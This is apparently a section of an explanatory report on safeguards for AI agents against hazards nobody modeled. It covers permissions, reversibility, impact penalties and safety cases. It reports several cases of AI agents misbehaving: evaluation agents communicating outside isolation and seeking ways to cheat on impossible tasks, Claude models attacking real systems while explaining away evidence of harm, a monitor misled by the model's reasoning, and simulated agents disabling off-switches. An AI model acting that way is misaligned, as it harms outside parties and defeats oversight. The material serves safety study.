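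On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the server, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. Its staff removed exposed credentials, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

People had noticed outcomes that contradicted the model, but the leaders of the July response did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant. They repaired the failed server and left in place the assumption that agents could not communicate through it. A shared list of assumptions, with the May observation recorded next to "agents are isolated", might have changed that decision, but only if the people on call had read it.

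These warnings look clearer now than they did then, and OpenAI writes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". Neither OpenAI nor Axios says how many similar alerts staff rightly dismissed in the same weeks, and without that number nobody can tell how unreasonable the June 27 decision was. METR's findings do not settle this either. Its researchers had six days on site, studied mostly the period from July 7 to July 13, and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation. They also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading.

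Another assumption was that agents could finish their tasks honestly or stop. Nobody had made this a condition for running the test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR likewise found that the agents who started looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was accidentally impossible. The figures needed to identify the unsolved tasks existed, but what agents would do together when they were stuck seems to have been largely unforeseen. OpenAI describes agents with different tasks collaborating outside their boundaries "with unpredictable consequences".

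### The Claude evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces three break-ins by Claude models to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests. The misunderstanding had left internet access open without either company knowing. The break-ins occurred across six of the 141,006 runs.

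Both companies thus assumed that the isolation constraint was satisfied. Checking it would have been fairly easy, but neither company noticed the problem at the time. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything. Anthropic started looking on July 23 and found all three incidents by the next day.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the first scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

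Anthropic also revised its explanation of the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the AI models, which had treated real systems as part of the exercise because the prompt had told them they were offline. By September it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers strengthened the evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

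The two explanations lead to different entries. If a wrong setting was the only cause, an entry saying "check that the environment is offline" is enough. If the models also explain away signs that they are causing harm, a similar incident could happen wherever the signs are mixed, and an entry about monitors is needed too. A monitor that read Claude Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of its actions in the incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

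Anthropic's pre-release tests also had a gap, because they had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic had seen milder versions of the behaviour before, but apparently nobody there had thought to test this combination. When the company then built such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The rates are hard to interpret, since an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models that judged the setting to be fake were right. But they show that a gap can be measured quickly once someone has identified it. Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

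For most of the constraints in these three cases, somebody could have written down the missing or false assumption beforehand, and in some cases somebody already had the evidence. Hindsight exaggerates how foreseeable the problems were, because a hazard is easy to name once it has been investigated. Still, if the cases are at all typical, much of the work is getting what people already know into the model used to make decisions.

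### The assurance–revision loop

Krentsel and colleagues propose a procedure for this, which they call the assurance–revision loop. In ordinary development, an AI agent revises only the software. This loop can also change the written requirements and the model of the environment. It starts whenever evidence seriously weakens confidence in the software, before or after release, and has five steps:

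1. Preserve the evidence needed to reproduce what happened.
2. Decide what has to change: the software, the requirements, the model of the environment, the evaluator or a safeguard in operation.
3. Revise it.
4. Run the ordinary development loop again.
5. Release the result gradually, with limited exposure, set conditions for stopping and a tested way to recover.

The second step determines whether the lesson lasts. If the robot put a crate on a shelf that its checklist marked as overloaded, the software is at fault, and the team has to fix it and add a test that would catch the same error. If the requirements didn't include keeping crates on the shelf, people have to add that requirement. If the model has no variable for load, the team has to add one, then revise the rules and tests that should use it. In its July repair, OpenAI treated the incident as a server fault, although the model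 of the environment was also wrong.

Krentsel and colleagues also want a running monitor for each important observable assumption. Such a monitor could have raised an alarm, before any harm occurred, when a test machine that was supposed to be offline reached an outside address. The monitor needs an owner and a response decided in advance, since the people who received the June 27 alert let the run continue. Monitors based on the same documents as the software can also share its omissions, so Krentsel and colleagues recommend adding independent measurements.

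They also find a missing requirement in the Claude cases. Nothing required the models to stop or ask when the environment contradicted the prompt. Such a rule is attractive because any contradiction would trigger it, so nobody would have to list the hazards in advance. However, the agent has to recognize the contradiction, and Claude Mythos 5 took the real date on the systems it reached as proof that they were staged. A separate program that compares the stated conditions with network records would be less susceptible to this kind of misreading.

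Maintaining the lessons is also difficult. Krentsel and colleagues define a lesson as a rule that links a class of failures to a fix, stored with its evidence, scope, owner and conditions for review. The scope is difficult to choose. "Do not load shelf 14" prevents one accident, while "check the strength of anything that will carry a crate" would also cover trolleys and mezzanine floors but require many more checks. Lessons also go out of date. If engineers double a waiting time to cope with a slow web service, someone should undo the change when the service is fixed. In the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades, the rules grew inconsistent and hard to maintain, and AI agents can now propose lessons faster than people can check them.

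The loop is a proposal that combines established practices from safety and software engineering, and Krentsel and colleagues do not test it as a whole. They call for benchmarks with deliberately hidden omissions to measure how well a team finds gaps that nobody has pointed out. The loop's main limit is that it needs evidence to start, so it can address an unmodeled hazard only after something has gone wrong, or nearly wrong, somewhere.

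### Finding blind spots from human feedback

People can sometimes supply the evidence before an accident by watching a system work and objecting to what it does. In 2018 Ramya Ramakrishnan, Ece Kamar and colleagues studied agents that learn in a simulator and then act in a world with features the simulator lacked. For example, a car trained without emergency vehicles may mistake an ambulance for a large white van. They say an agent has a blind spot when its description of the situation doesn't distinguish between cases that call for different actions, so it makes serious mistakes in some of them and can't tell which.

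A person who can see the missing feature either corrects the agent's actions or demonstrates better ones. The resulting labels conflict, because the same description is sometimes followed by an objection and sometimes not. Suppose the warehouse robot describes a group of shelves only as "grey, empty, by the door", and a worker watches it load them 50 times. The worker objects four times, on seeing a bent bracket that the description omits. This 8% objection rate is far above the 2% risk of collapse at which loading stops being worthwhile, if a placement gains 1 unit and a collapse loses 50, even though a majority vote would call the shelves safe by 46 to 4. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because a worker who wrongly objected to 2% of sound shelves would make four or more objections by chance less than 2% of the time.

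Ramakrishnan and co-workers therefore estimate how noisy the feedback is instead of counting votes, then train a classifier to predict blind spots in unlabelled situations. In tests on two simple video games, this method predicted blind spots better than the baselines, and the agent could use the predictions to decide when to ask for help. The kind of feedback mattered because a correction shows that an action was wrong, whereas a demonstration that differs from the agent's choice may only show that both actions were good.

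This turns an unmodeled hazard into something close to a recorded gap. The robot learns to ask about grey shelves by the door, although it still has no variable for brackets and cannot tell bent ones from straight ones. An engineer who reads the 50 cases may work out what the worker saw and add the variable.

Feedback of this kind reveals only what the person can perceive, so it would miss loose fixings inside a wall. It also requires the person to stay attentive through long stretches when nothing happens, as the operator of Uber's car had to do.

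## Limits that do not require naming the hazard

Incident reports and human feedback can fill a gap in a safeguard's model only after someone has seen a problem. A limit on what a system may do can help sooner. A pressure relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of what caused the rise, and a nuclear reactor's control rods drop under gravity when active control fails. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) uses such devices as a pattern for restricting AI agents. An engineer can fit a relief valve without listing everything that might overheat the boiler, but must know that pressure can burst it.

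### Permission by default

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends default-deny, where a system refuses every action that nobody has explicitly allowed, and least privilege, where each program gets only the access its job requires. It argues for default-deny because the resulting mistakes are easier to notice. Users soon complain if they can't do something useful, but a harmful action the designer forgot to forbid may go unnoticed because everything works as usual.

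Default-deny therefore reverses the effect of an omission. The warehouse robot goes ahead when its checklist lacks an entry, but it would stop if its list of permissions lacked one. If the file agent may only list and delete files in one store, it cannot send email or change a database, so it cannot cause harm through those actions, including harm nobody has imagined. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent cannot misuse a credential that does not exist in the system, however capable it is.

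These limits protect only against harm from the actions they forbid. The file agent has to delete files, so it can still delete the price list that a supplier's computer reads. The warehouse robot has to put crates on shelves, so it can still put them on the weak shelves.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) warns that permissions may each look harmless but together create a risk that reviewing them one by one misses. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send email can leak the records. An agent without access to the records may still have the authority to approve someone else's access.

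Narrow permissions make an agent less flexible, and flexibility is much of the reason for using one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging least privilege by the requests it wrongly refuses, the delays it causes and the burden it puts on users, as well as by the attacks it prevents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for permissions that change with the current task. Agents do not reliably limit themselves to the tools they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests of 11 agents on 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

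### Actions that someone can undo

A safeguard can let reversible actions run and hold the rest for approval, as the lunar rover's executor does. This protects against mistakes that nobody listed in advance, if someone notices them in time and undoing them works. In classical planning, according to *POLAR* (2026), an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the state that existed before it.

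In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) say exact restoration is possible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. They then tested some common ways of undoing an agent's work.

In one test, an agent edited a file and another writer later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed that edit but also erased the other writer's change, in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the saved copy with both edits removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

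Another test used Git, a program that tracks versions of files. The researchers' draft register listed saving a new version as restorable. But if the agent did this while merging two lines of work, the documented undo command restored the files but lost the record that the merge was unfinished. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

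Undoing effects on the outside world is harder still. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always restore an agent's own context to an earlier point, but can only partly restore the world the agent has changed. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability in agents that keep a memory between tasks. Reversing an external effect, such as a payment, is even rarer.

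### A penalty for side effects

Instead of sorting actions into classes, a designer can charge an agent for how much each action changes what it could do next. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent its real task and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could still collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

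Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximizes its task reward R minus a scaled penalty:

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose a robot has to reach a door and a crate is in the way. It can push the crate into a corner, where it will be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route. With three auxiliary goals and λ = 0.67, the scores are:

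| Action | Crate to left wall | Crate to right wall | Robot to charger | Task reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the crate into the corner | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Walk around | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.88 |

Pushing the crate changes the auxiliary values by 20 out of 30, which lowers the robot's score by 0.67 × 20/30, or about 0.45. Walking around it lowers the score by only 0.02, so the robot leaves the crate alone, although nobody specified that stuck crates are bad.

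The penalty counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to reach goals. If it counted only losses, an agent could disable its off-switch without penalty, because staying switched on makes almost every goal easier to reach.

In five small grid worlds, the full method achieved the best available outcome each time, while an ordinary learning agent did so in only two. In four of the worlds, the best outcome was to complete the task without the side effect. In the fifth, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch, so the best outcome was to leave the switch alone and not finish. Five random goals were enough in the crate test. A version that looked only one step ahead disabled its off-switch, because the benefit of doing so came later. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the run and reduced every auxiliary value to zero,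 which gave a negative score of 1 − λ.

This method can make up for something the designers forgot to value, but it still needs a correct prediction. If the robot's model predicts that a weak shelf will hold, the penalty for putting a crate on it stays low, because the prediction leaves out the changes in auxiliary values that a collapse would cause. The planning agents in the grid worlds had perfect models of their surroundings.

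The later record is mixed. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers separately measured the damage to green patterns that its reward ignored. Compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, the results were:

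| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with others appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |

The method needed only one auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. But the agent eventually stopped moving as the researchers raised λ. An agent trained with a cruder penalty on any change from the starting state did less damage in two of the tasks but earned less reward, and it usually earned nothing when new cells appeared at random.

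Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, identify deeper problems. Doing nothing is a poor standard of safety for a car on a highway. An agent may also get no credit for a repair. If it opens the front door and the wind could then knock over a vase, the penalty applies when the door opens, whether or not the agent closes it again. In a chaotic environment, an agent that predicts well will find that almost every action has large effects, so it may do nothing.

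Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of reviewers and adjust λ as the agent works. After each action they add η(ℓ − α) to λ, where ℓ is the observed harm on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the target rate and η is the step size. With a target rate of 5%, one fully harmful action raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it.

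They tested this on 300 programming problems. An agent wrote three solutions to each, and the most thorough one had a 50% chance of coming with a secret instruction to insert a security flaw. Reviewers based on a weaker AI model scored the solutions:

| Policy | Flawed solutions used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the least thorough solution | 0% | 12.0% |
| Adjusted penalty, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
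| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The control is precise, but it reduced the number of solved problems by about half. In a text adventure game with ethical choices, however, the agent scored 55.5 points with a 15% target and 54.0 without oversight. It scored 35.0 when it always took the least harmful option. Overman and Bayati assume that the fallback action is harmless and that someone observes the harm, and they acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

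### Isolation and what a proof can cover

Isolation limits where an action's effects can go. Saltzer and Schroeder define complete isolation as a state in which neither information nor control can flow between compartments. Complete isolation stops any harm that would have to cross the boundary, but it also prevents useful work beyond it. Isolation also depends on the boundary being where people think it is. In 2026, a misconfigured internet connection and a shared software server opened boundaries that Anthropic and OpenAI believed were closed.

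Moon and Varshney use PocketFlow, a small program that runs AI agents and carries out their requests, to show how much a proof can establish about such limits. Their policy lets an agent read only files inside its workspace, use only tools on an approved list and take only a set number of steps. The proof treats the AI model as a procedure that may return any action the program's interface can express.

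The proof first shows that no sequence of actions can make an abstract model of the program break the policy. It then shows that every step in a more detailed model matches a permitted step in the abstract one, so by induction the detailed model never breaks the policy either. The proof checker Dafny verified both parts. The result, Theorem 3.2, holds however the AI was trained and whatever it is trying to do, and a more capable AI still cannot get around the policy through the interface.

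This guarantee is very strong within its scope, but the detailed model leaves out concurrency (several processes running at once), timing, hardware faults and side channels, which leak information through traces such as a program's power use. The guarantee also doesn't cover deception and other harms that depend on what the agent's words mean. It holds only if every external effect passes through the interface. If the interface includes a general command line, the proof can cover permission to use the command line but not everything that someone can do with it.

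The policy may also be incomplete. Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal descriptions, including one for an agent that reads documents from an approved list. Their template had a field for tool calls but none for documents. In one version, the language model left the tool-call field empty. The statement "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because no calls were recorded, and nothing monitored the documents. Dafny accepted the proof, and the description passed all three of the researchers' quality checks.

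Even a complete proof that the agent complies with its policy would not protect the supplier's price list from deletion. If deletion is an approved tool and the policy allows the agent to delete old files, every step it takes to delete the list complies with the policy.

### Margins and gradual release

A safety margin limits a quantity that the designer must already know matters, such as load. Halving the permitted load on every shelf guards against many unlisted weaknesses, but it gives up half the capacity. A crate that leaks corrosive liquid can still destroy a lightly loaded shelf.

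Gradual release limits how many people or places a mistake can reach. Suppose a company wants to put new robots in 100 warehouses, each with 1,000 placements a day, and an unknown fault causes a shelf to collapse in one of every 500 placements. Releasing the robots everywhere leads to about 200 collapses on the first day, while starting with one warehouse leads to about two. The company can then bring back the old robots, although this does not repair the collapsed shelves.

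There is about a 14% chance that the first warehouse has no collapse that day, so a longer trial is safer, though it also delays the benefits. Even a long trial may miss a leak that takes years to weaken a wall, or a problem that arises only at scale. A trial with one agent could not have shown that 1,200 supposedly isolated agents would communicate.

### Several independent checks

Extra checks can catch a failure even if no one knows in advance what will cause it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes such checks to catch misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers intended) in AI models that roughly match human experts. Developers would audit a model repeatedly during training, using largely independent methods such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found warning signs, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage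 of training and try again. They would also keep monitoring the model during a gradual release.

The value of extra checks depends on how independent they are. If three checks each miss 10% of problems and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1%. If half of each check's misses are problems that none of the three can detect, together they miss about 5%, or 50 times as many. Similarly, a monitor that read Claude Mythos 5's reasoning came to share its mistaken belief that everything was simulated.

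Repeated training attempts create another problem, which Anthropic calls selection pressure. Suppose the checks catch 99% of misaligned models and pass every aligned one. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 99% of attempts do, about half of the models that pass are misaligned. A pass would then take about 50 attempts on average, so a long run of failures is a warning. The proposal recommends changing plans if attempts keep failing in consistent ways. It acknowledges that the approach gives up highly confident arguments for safety, and that the checks may fail against systems much better than people at reasoning.

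### How evolution copes with the unforeseen

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that evolution handles unforeseen change without predicting it. Developers of AI systems usually collect the problems they expect, train one system on them and deploy it. Evolution instead produces many different organisms, each in effect a bet on how to survive. Changes in one species create new problems for others, and lineages that cannot cope die out. Almost any feature can change, including how an animal learns. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels reached North America's Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and spread rapidly, although conditions there were very different from those they had evolved in.

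Evolution has also produced general caution. Mice fear open spaces and toads avoid large moving things without identifying a particular predator. But this caution evolved through the deaths of animals that lacked it. Past survival also does not guarantee future survival, since trilobites went extinct after lasting more than 200 million years.

A company could use several robot designs so that one hidden flaw would not affect every warehouse. Lehman and colleagues point out that developers usually deploy many copies of the same system, which can then all fail together. Diversity is good protection when a company can survive losing some sites, but poor protection against a disaster that is unacceptable even once. Their argument relies on biology and a critique of current methods, so it offers little basis for estimating how much diversity would help AI systems.

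### What general limits still have to get right

These limits partly avoid the problem of missing entries because they contain no list of hazards. A person can check all four kinds of action in PocketFlow's interface, but nobody can finish a list of everything that might go wrong. Designers still have to describe correctly which actions are reversible, where the boundary lies and what crosses it, and an unmodeled hazard can make that description wrong.

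Putting a crate on a shelf can cause permanent damage if the shelf falls. A designer who has never thought about weak shelves will class the action as reversible, since the robot can pick the crate up again. Waghmare and Sufi's classes have the same limit, because they describe what happens when an action succeeds as requested and leave out malfunctions.

Data crossing a boundary can be just as easy to miss. Waghmare and Sufi replayed records of agents that attackers had manipulated, and found 29 runs in which they could identify the harmful action. A rule requiring approval only before changes would have stopped 18 of these actions. A stricter rule would have stopped all 29, but only because it treated fetching a web page as a way to send data out. Fetching a page looks like reading, but the address an agent requests can contain private information.

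General limits also do not refute the argument about two worlds with the same record, because they prevent a collapse only by ruling out safe placements on shelves that look the same.

### The price of blanket caution

That loss can be large. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the stricter rule would have triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without an interruption.

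Targeted information can preserve more of the useful work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes language-model agents whose favours for one team sometimes damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for such damage cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but agents also granted fewer of these favours (70.5%, down from 77.5%). Automatic tests that reported errors caused by earlier changes seemed to help agents keep granting favours in safer ways, but these tests report only the errors that someone designed them to detect.

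Which approach is better depends on the stakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 shelves would fall under a full crate and each full crate is worth 1 unit. A half-full crate is worth half as much, and only one of those 10 shelves would fall under it. A test for worn brackets costs 0.05 units per shelf and finds six of the 10 weak shelves, which the robot then avoids. The other four are weak for reasons nobody has thought of.

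| Policy | Collapse costs 50 | Collapse costs 200 | Collapse costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full crates, no test | 490 | −1,010 | −9,010 |
| Full crates, bracket test | 740 | 140 | −3,060 |
| Half-full crates, no test | 449.5 | 299.5 | −500.5 |
| No crates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The targeted test is best when the loss from a collapse is small. Half-full crates become better once that loss exceeds about 147 units, because they also protect most of the shelves that the test misses. Above about 500 units, leaving the shelves empty is best.

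## Safety cases built on partial models

A company can give its warehouse robots load margins, narrow permissions and a gradual release, but someone still has to decide whether the robots are safe enough to use. In many industries, developers support that decision with a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Developers can only argue about what is in their model of the system, so a safety case can have the same gaps as the safeguard it defends.

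### One small safety case

In a common notation, claims are statements about the world, evidence is data that supports them, and arguments connect evidence to claims or one claim to another. A safety case for the robot might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Placing a crate does no harm |
| Sub-claims | The gripper holds the crate, the path is clear, and the shelf is empty |
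| Evidence | 10,000 test lifts, 5,000 test drives, and camera trials on 2,000 shelves |
| Completeness claim | The three sub-claims cover every way a placement can do harm |
| Defeater | The camera trials took place by day, but the robots also work at night |
| Residual doubt | Dust may blur the camera between weekly cleanings |

The sub-claims do not imply the top claim by themselves. They do so only together with the completeness claim.

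*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a photo of the robot pushing a crate onto an occupied shelf. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a possible miscount of the trials. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence, even if accurate, supports the claim. The entry about daylight is undercutting, because good results by day are weak evidence about performance at night.

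Suppose the team repeats the camera trials at night, gets the same results and closes the defeater. It also judges that dust is rare and does little harm, and accepts the remaining risk. The team has now addressed every recorded doubt, so managers who read the case have good reason to be more confident about the cameras, but no new reason to think the shelves will hold, because the team never put a crate on a shelf during the trials.

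### Confidence without a new search

Barrett, Fox and colleagues show how to turn such doubts into a number. If the sub-claims S₁ to Sₙ and the side-claim W that joins them are independent, the argument supports the top claim C with a confidence of

P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ).

Suppose the team is 95% confident in each of the three sub-claims and 98% confident in the completeness claim, which makes its overall confidence 84%. If further trials raise each sub-claim to 99%, overall confidence rises to 95%, although nobody has looked for a fourth condition. Leaving out the completeness claim amounts to giving it 100%, and overall confidence would then have risen from 86% to 97%.

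Writing down the completeness claim helps because the total confidence is a product, so it cannot exceed the confidence in any one claim. If a sceptical reviewer is 60% confident in the completeness claim, more camera testing cannot raise the total above 60%, and the team would do better to look for missing conditions.

These numbers deserve little trust as absolute values. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of a case about cyberattacks and found that each part needed 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who devised the method, recommend it only for comparing arguments. In interviews for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance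 Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway wrote that they knew of little evidence that any such technique gives trustworthy results, and that proponents usually offer a plausible example instead of a controlled experiment.

### Looking for doubts that nobody has recorded

Safety engineers have several methods for finding what a case leaves out. One is to look for assurance deficits, which are gaps in knowledge that prevent full confidence in a claim, such as the lack of night trials. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes the value of finding these deficits early, but warns that people who write safety cases may assume reviewers know as much about the system as its developers do. A reviewer who has never visited the warehouse may not notice that the case leaves out the walls.

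Eliminative argumentation builds confidence by removing reasons for doubt. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein) proposed this as a basis for judging how much confidence an argument deserves. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as the absence of doubt and requires an eliminative argument to identify "all sources of doubt". An argument that meets this requirement must therefore claim that its list of doubts is complete. A team that removes all seven of its recorded doubts looks more successful than a team that removes seven of eight, even if the only difference is that the second team searched harder.

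A traditional case makes a positive argument from evidence to a top claim (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, 2024). The Assurance 2.0 method (Bloomfield and Rushby, *Assurance 2.0*, 2020) adds a systematic search for defeaters and a decision about any residual doubts. Its positive argument should be deductive wherever possible, so case writers must state their completeness claims. During the search, they can also write a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. An unresolved defeater leaves the affected claim and every claim above it unsupported. Case writers should stop only when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

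That strict rule applies to recorded defeaters. The method's way of weighing evidence is more useful for testing the completeness claim. A result is strong evidence if it is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose the robot team is 60% confident that its list of conditions is complete, and a second team looks for others and finds none. If the second team visited the warehouse and had a 70% chance of exposing an incomplete list, finding nothing raises confidence to 83%. If it only read the first team's documents and had perhaps a 10% chance, confidence rises to just 62.5%. The two groups that analyzed the warfarin service worked from the same diagram and shared its omissions, so a second review could realistically add that little confidence.

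Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend that a safety case be challenged in three rounds: by its authors, by their colleagues who did not work on it, and by outsiders. They compare the process to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence largely cancel out. This works when the biases point in opposite directions, but not when both sides lack the same knowledge.

### Acknowledging unknown unknowns

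Their paper also has a 19-question checklist for people who write safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. One question is whether the writers have "acknowledged that some risks remain inherently unpredictable".

That acknowledgement changes very little by itself because, like the catch-all line on the robot's checklist, it is true of every system. It also fits badly into Assurance 2.0. Treating it as an unresolved defeater would leave every top claim permanently unsupported. If it were recorded as a residual doubt instead, someone would have to assess its risk, which can't be done because nobody can estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm they can't describe.

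Barrett, Fox and colleagues recognize this problem in their cyberattack example. The developer relies on monitoring to detect any new type of attack within a day, so that it can take the AI model offline within a week. But monitoring may miss an attack because it is new. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

The checklist's sample answer improves on the question because it includes a plan for monitoring unforeseen risks. Acknowledging that such risks may exist is useful if it leads to a measure like monitoring, a wider margin or an earlier expiry date. If deleting it would not change any test, limit or date, the acknowledgement does nothing for safety and may make the document look more thorough than it is.

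More specific questions probably help more. Another item, on interactions between the AI system and the infrastructure around it, might have led the file agent's developers to the supplier's computer. Harms are still easy to leave out. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that their own example fragment considers only monetary harm, so all its claims about losses could be true even if an attack killed hospital patients.

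### An external review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that to cause such harm, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is an understanding of its own circumstances, such as how people oversee it. Google DeepMind used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities.

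Six reviewers from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's in London and SaferAI examined this case and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. The review took about four person-months and used Assurance 2.0, a method co-developed by Bloomfield, one of the reviewers. Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft.

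Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. They could already tell that the case was incomplete, and their combined notes contained many of the concerns that the later analysis developed. They did not have time to pursue some of the early doubts. For example, the argument treats scheming as an ability a model either has or lacks, although a model might have only part of it. The argument also overlooks that a model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.

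The structured review then identified what was missing more precisely:

| Missing from the case | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A definition of severe harm | Nobody can tell which harms the top claim covers |
| A description of the deployed system | The tests covered only the language model, but memory and tools can add abilities |
| The meaning of "internal deployment" | It could refer to one laboratory or to all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
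| An argument that the list of threats is complete | Harm could come by another route |
| Measurable conditions for expiry | Developers are working to improve some of the abilities that the model supposedly lacks |

Google DeepMind had considered three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. The reviewers looked for others and found several that did not require top-level stealth. In one, which does not require a misaligned model, employees gradually hand over so much work to AI that nobody understands the systems well enough to notice an error.

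The reviewers also challenged the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events show that a single accepted change can do enormous damage, but because they were accidents, they are weaker evidence about whether a scheming model could get such a change accepted on purpose.

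The reviewers found that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use.

It is hard to tell how much the structured method contributed. It turned general doubts into specific counterexamples and produced an 11-part description of the deployed system. But the reviewers had studied Assurance 2.0 in the week before their first reading, and no other team reviewed the case without using the method. The reviewers also held the case to the standard of a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or meant it only as research.

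### Completeness asserted without evidence

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to reuse the same case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots for shared workspaces and wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' code.

They found that one step in the argument had "completeness asserted without evidence". The step divides situational awareness into knowing facts about language models and their oversight, using those facts, and seeking new ones. Showing that a model lacks situational awareness under this definition is reassuring only if the definition omits nothing that matters. The RobotCorp team objected that an agent might try different configurations until one worked, without understanding its situation.

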